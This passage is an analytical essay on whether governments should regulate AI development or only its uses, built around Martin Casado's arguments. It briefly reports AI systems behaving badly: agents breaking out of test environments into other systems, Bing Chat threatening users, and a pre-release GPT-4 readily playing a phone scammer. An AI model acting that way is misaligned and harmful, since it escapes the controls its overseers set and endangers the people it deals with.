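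The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general rule for making software. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products sold in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law largely exempts open-source developers who don't sell their work, and aircraft and medical devices are covered by separate rules. It is too new to show whether such duties improve security or, as Casado would expect, mostly burden small companies. But it makes it hard to argue that regulating AI development would break with how governments treat all other software.

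### Who answers for a scam call?

Labenz tested Casado's position with a product that already existed in 2024, an AI agent that takes a phone number and a goal, then calls the person and holds the whole conversation. Both men agreed that a customer who tells the agent to pose as a bank and get someone's password is guilty. Fraud law applies whatever tool the customer chose, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with artificial voices also covers AI voices. So far the example supports Casado's position, since old laws handled a new technology well.

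When Labenz asked about the company selling the agent, Casado replied, "Why not the telephone company?" He was warning that blame could spread to everyone involved. Telephone companies do have duties here. Congress passed a law in 2019 that led regulators to require carriers to verify caller identities. In 2024 one carrier, Lingo Telecom, agreed to pay $1 million for passing on calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Casado also pointed out that gun makers are not liable for shootings. But Congress gave them special protection in 2005, after a series of lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to how the law treats other manufacturers.

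Labenz then proposed that a company offering such an agent should make sure it refuses "egregiously criminal requests", and Casado called this "totally fair". He said he would support intervention if a company had done nearly all the work of a crime, leaving a small step that anybody could take, and if crime was the product's main use. The second condition would probably exclude the calling agent he had just conceded should refuse such requests, because most of its customers probably want to book appointments or sell something. The first condition is more persuasive. Someone with Metasploit still has to choose a target and carry out the attack, while the calling agent talks to the victim, adapts to the answers and can repeat the call thousands of times. The company also runs the service, so it can check instructions and close accounts.

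However, the duty is difficult to confine to how AI is used. The seller can filter requests, but it probably relies on another company's model, and how reliably that model refuses depends largely on its training. When Labenz tested GPT-4 before its release, it readily played a scammer, and OpenAI took several versions to get it to refuse. If the law makes the seller responsible, the seller will want a model that refuses dependably, and some of the pressure will pass to the developer through contracts. Casado could welcome that as a market solution, but it won't stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model privately, with no seller to refuse the request.

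### Can the law define AI?

On the 2026 podcast, Casado gave another reason to avoid rules on development. He said such rules have to describe the system they cover, and because AI has no stable definition, they create "tremendous loopholes". Developers can change the design until the description no longer fits. Ramaswamy added that a law written for today's language models might not apply to the next kind of model. He therefore wants laws that don't mention a particular technology.

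Laws that regulate use also need clear definitions. Ramaswamy cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a successful example of such a law, but *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), which shares a16z's preference for general laws, treats it as a warning. The Act makes it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. For decades, courts disagreed over whether this covered people who were allowed to use a system but did so for a forbidden purpose. That reading could have made criminals of employees who checked personal email at work. The Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021, when it ruled six to three that a police officer had not broken this law by looking up a licence plate for private reasons.

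Casado's argument works better for laws against fraud or discrimination, which don't need to define computers or AI. It therefore supports technology-neutral laws, but it doesn't fit some of the uses he would regulate. A law on deepfakes, for example, must distinguish them from edited photographs and parodies. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down part of a ban on computer-generated child sexual abuse images because it covered too much lawful material, and Congress had to write a narrower one.

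A compute threshold has the opposite weakness. Developers can tell fairly easily whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations, but that number may soon stop identifying the models lawmakers had in mind. Regulators can revise it, as they repeatedly revised the limits on computers, but they need their own way to find out what has changed. In 2002 the GAO found that officials had relied on what the computer industry told them.

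## Social media, and when there is enough evidence to act

Many people who want early rules for AI are thinking of social media. Lawmakers began to take its harms seriously only after billions of people had joined, and by then the companies were rich and hard to regulate. Casado responded to this argument in October 2024 at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. According to TechCrunch, he said that the United States already has a regulatory system built up over 30 years, and that if lawmakers got social media wrong, they should fix social media instead of trying to make up for it with AI. He repeated the complaint in his essay that December, placing part of the blame on policymakers "trying to remedy the perception that they missed their window".

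He is right that regret about one technology is not evidence about another. But the objection is about timing, and his reply doesn't explain how lawmakers would avoid being late again. Existing law was also poorly suited to fixing social media, because Congress had already written a special rule for the internet that protected companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, eight years before Facebook, generally bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Courts dismissed many lawsuits against platforms on that ground.

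Perault raised the objection again on the a16z podcast in January 2026, saying that some people think governments waited for research on social media and that waiting didn't work. This time Casado answered that social media was a use of the internet, and that nobody sensible wishes the internet had never existed because of it. He accepted that children, and perhaps political systems, may need protection from social media. He added that one could even say governments were "not aggressive enough", but that this would still be a complaint about use, whereas people now want to stop core AI research.

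This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop AI research, but few AI laws would do so. SB 1047 put conditions on the most expensive models and left most research alone. Casado also concedes more than he seems to notice, because the "use" here is a product that a company designs. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks they pose, including risks to children and elections, and to reduce them. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep out children under 16. Both laws bind the company before any user has done anything wrong. If a social network counts as a use of the internet, ChatGPT presumably counts as a use of a model, and Casado's reasoning would allow similar duties for it.

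Ramaswamy gave a different reply on the same podcast. He asked what anyone would have regulated in 1998, or when Facebook was a website for college students, and called it "a fairy tale" to claim that people could have foreseen what social media would become. He is mostly right about the 1990s. Congress did pass the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13 and is the main reason most social networks set their minimum age at 13. But the law did little to stop younger children from lying about their age, and its drafters were not thinking of algorithmic feeds designed to hold teenagers' attention.

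He is less convincing about what came later. In 2019 Facebook's researchers wrote on an internal slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The public found out in 2021, from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. By then the company had evidence that regulators could not see, so the problem was no longer a lack of foresight. Even so, the science remains unsettled. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that existing research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. Lawmakers may therefore wait decades for proof, but if they act on suspicion they may target the wrong thing.

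### A missed chance to secure the internet?

Casado considers the early internet a case where patience worked, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a missed opportunity. Newsom requested the report around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and the final version came out in June 2025. According to the report, engineers built the first networks for a small community of people who trusted one another, and the basic design stayed in place when strangers joined.

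Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure. Policymakers still kept responding to one incident at a time. After the Morris worm, a court punished Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became commercial it was too late to secure its foundations. Casado treats such prosecutions as evidence that the policy worked, while Bommasani and colleagues see the conviction as an example of courts filling in for rules that nobody had written. They want governments to assess risks early, while the design can still change, an approach they call "anticipatory governance".

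Their estimate of the cost of the delay is hard to follow. They write that the delay costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, had attacked the March draft in a review for the Internet Governance Project, under the heading "Really Bad History". The draft seemed to place the missed opportunity around 1975. Mueller pointed out that this was six years before anyone defined the internet protocol and 15 years before the public got access. The 1976 article blamed operating systems for poor security, so regulators would have needed to control those too, and perhaps the manufacture of computers.

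Mueller also thinks early control would have served whoever was powerful at the time. Telephone companies would have protected their revenue, and authoritarian governments would have used the International Telecommunication Union to keep out unwelcome information. As evidence, he cites OSI, an official set of networking standards that governments helped develop and that lost to the internet's protocols. He thinks nobody can usefully plan for a technology's effects more than three or four years ahead.

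Mueller is right about the dates. The final report still says researchers identified the weaknesses "decades earlier" than the worm, but there was no internet two decades before the worm. It is less clear that nobody could have known about the weaknesses. One of the worm's methods was to send a program more data than it had room for, so that the excess overwrote the memory that controlled what the computer did next. A study for the US Air Force had described that kind of attack in 1972. Many of the people writing software didn't use that knowledge, and a regulator might not have spread it any better.

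This dispute is about much longer forecasts than most AI rules need. Nobody in 1975 could have guessed how the world would use networks in 2005. But a developer that tests a finished model for the ability to find security flaws only has to learn what the model can do now, which is well within Mueller's limit of three or four years. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its deployment than the internet's designers had. Mueller's better objection to general rules for models is that the danger depends on the setting. A rule for flight control software has to suit aircraft, and he expects a rule for all models to miss the hazards that matter.

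### Rules that would produce the evidence

The California report accepts much of Casado's test. It tells policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and Mueller singled out this passage for praise. But it also accepts evidence other than harm that has already happened, including simulations and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. The report notes that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

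Bommasani and colleagues are also concerned about who holds the evidence. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but developers know the most about their own models, and much of the report's evidence of growing danger comes from them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

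Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Casado's essay among recent calls to wait for evidence, and argue that such calls can be self-defeating. If governments won't act without evidence and companies have little reason to publish it, the evidence may never appear. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Not knowing the risks can be a reason to postpone a ban, but Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to require labels sooner.

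They list 15 process rules for AI, such as registering the most advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They doubt that companies will do enough of this voluntarily, because an engineer's written warning can hurt the company in court. Bad publicity is another deterrent. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft dealt with the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong.

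Casado's general reply on the a16z podcast was that a rule for an unknown risk may miss the harm or make it worse. This is a strong argument against substantive rules. A ban on releasing large open-weight models, for instance, might send their users to foreign ones. The argument is weaker against a duty to report incidents, because the reports would help identify the risks. Someone would still have to define "incident", and a poor definition would produce many useless reports.

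Sriram Krishnan raised a more specific worry when he interviewed Casado in 2024. He said that once every developer has to file a safety plan, someone will compare the plans and call open-source models unsafe because their developers did less work on their plans. Casper and colleagues answer that if information leads to stricter rules, it will be because it persuaded people. But one of their 15 proposals would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, which is very close to what Krishnan feared.

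Casado also worries about uncertainty. In January 2026 he said that an investor had recently withdrawn an offer to a startup because nobody knew what rules were coming, and that this would probably kill the company. This is one anecdote, but the harm is plausible. However, he blames the uncertainty more than any particular rule, and a modest law that stayed in place would reduce that uncertainty. California's SB 53, which took effect that month, is an attempt at such a law, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

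Casado does not object to voluntary testing. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked him about the leading developers' promises to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had also promised to stop scaling up if it could not make those abilities safe. Casado said companies should do "whatever they want", and added that many people close to these policies had told him they were afraid regulators would step in otherwise. If that fear led companies to test, the threat of regulation has already produced some of the evidence he wants.

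In the same conversation, Casado cited gene editing as an example of patience outside computing. He said that when scientists invented CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, they policed themselves to some extent and there was not much regulation. But since 2015 Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would create a baby with edited genes. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first known case in 2018, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. American lawmakers left laboratory research open and blocked one application before the first known case. That fits Casado's preference for regulating uses, but it doesn't support waiting for harm before regulating.

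### What would change Casado's mind

Casado has described several kinds of evidence that would make him reconsider. In August 2024 he told Krishnan that AI would have to make possible a threat that networked software could not already pose. He told Labenz the same year that he would reconsider if there were a mechanism with "massive destructive power", or if AI grew exponentially or improved itself. In January 2026 his example was a system that its makers could not contain. He has not said what rules should follow; he told Labenz, and said again in January, only that "the conversation" could begin.

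The best evidence for a new kind of threat came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

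By the standard Casado applied to the internet, AI has probably met the condition he set in August 2024. His test compares AI with networked software, and no search engine or network scanner could have worked out a new mathematical attack. Casado could object that people have been breaking codes for centuries and only the codebreaker is new, but that compares AI with people, not with earlier software. The announcement concerned possible attacks rather than damage already done, but the internet's asymmetry also concerned possible attacks.

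The companies also discovered this before any customer could use the models. A law that covered only use would not have required them to look for such abilities or to tell the US government first, as they did.

The evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. Casado told Labenz that nuclear reactions and living things can grow exponentially and that computer systems had not. This is an odd claim for him to make, since Slammer at first doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds. He probably meant that no computer system had become more capable in this way. He also said that good studies showed that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, would never happen.

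Many of the people who build these systems now take it seriously. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies in July 2026, warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. Six months earlier, Ramaswamy had described an "emerging consensus" that engineers were not building anything of that sort.

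Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. According to Decrypt, it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. AI is therefore already helping to build its successors, which Casado had said would not happen. It is still unclear whether each generation will speed up the next enough to cause runaway progress.

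Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), Thallam (2026) denies that the models outsmarted anyone. Writing for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Thallam blames faulty test environments and argues that cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented the failures.

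If that is right, the companies failed to contain systems that they could have contained, and Casado's condition has not been met. But that doesn't mean lawmakers should leave development alone. The failures happened during testing, and Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report them, which is the sort of process rule Casper and colleagues want. The law on hacking doesn't fit this case well, because it mostly punishes people who break in intentionally, and here an agent broke in during a test. An ordinary program with the same faulty setup would probably have done nothing.

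In September 2026, before the cryptography announcement, Casado discussed self-improvement and cybersecurity with Ghodsi and compared the damage from AI with the damage from worms. Damage was a different test from his earlier ones, which were about what AI can do and whether people can control it.

### Dawn Song's position

Casado relies heavily on Dawn Song, the Berkeley security researcher, for his claim that marginal risk is an open question. He told Sriram Krishnan in August 2024 that she thought it was too early to make policy, but this was only part of her view. Three months earlier, Song had published *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

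Others share that part of his view. Brice reported that at an event with Casado in December 2024, Song said there was "a madness about AI regulation". She counted 120 federal proposals and 600 more in the states over the previous year, and thought many of them were rushed. She and 16 others also wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in 2024. It asks for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter ones. It also calls for a blueprint that sets out in advance which policies fit which conditions. Casado has never supplied one for his own conditions.

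Casper and colleagues found that proposal too vague to act on, and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. Song was not one of the five, and Casper and colleagues thank her for discussing their paper with them.

Her later work is closer to theirs. In April 2025 Song and several colleagues published *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, which predicts that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can fail many times and try again, while a defender needs reliable fixes and time to install them. Song was also a senior adviser on the California report and co-wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 article in Science which argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites that article.

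In January 2026 Casado was still citing Song for the view that marginal risk was an open research question, although by then she had given at least a provisional answer for cybersecurity. In July she signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which lists her as a vice president of AI research at Meta. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown.

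Writing in a personal capacity, Song added that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, and that without safeguards this could enable cyberattacks at scale. Casado can fairly reply that skilled hackers could already do the same to one target at a time. But he can't keep citing her as someone who thinks it is too early for governments to concern themselves with how companies develop AI.
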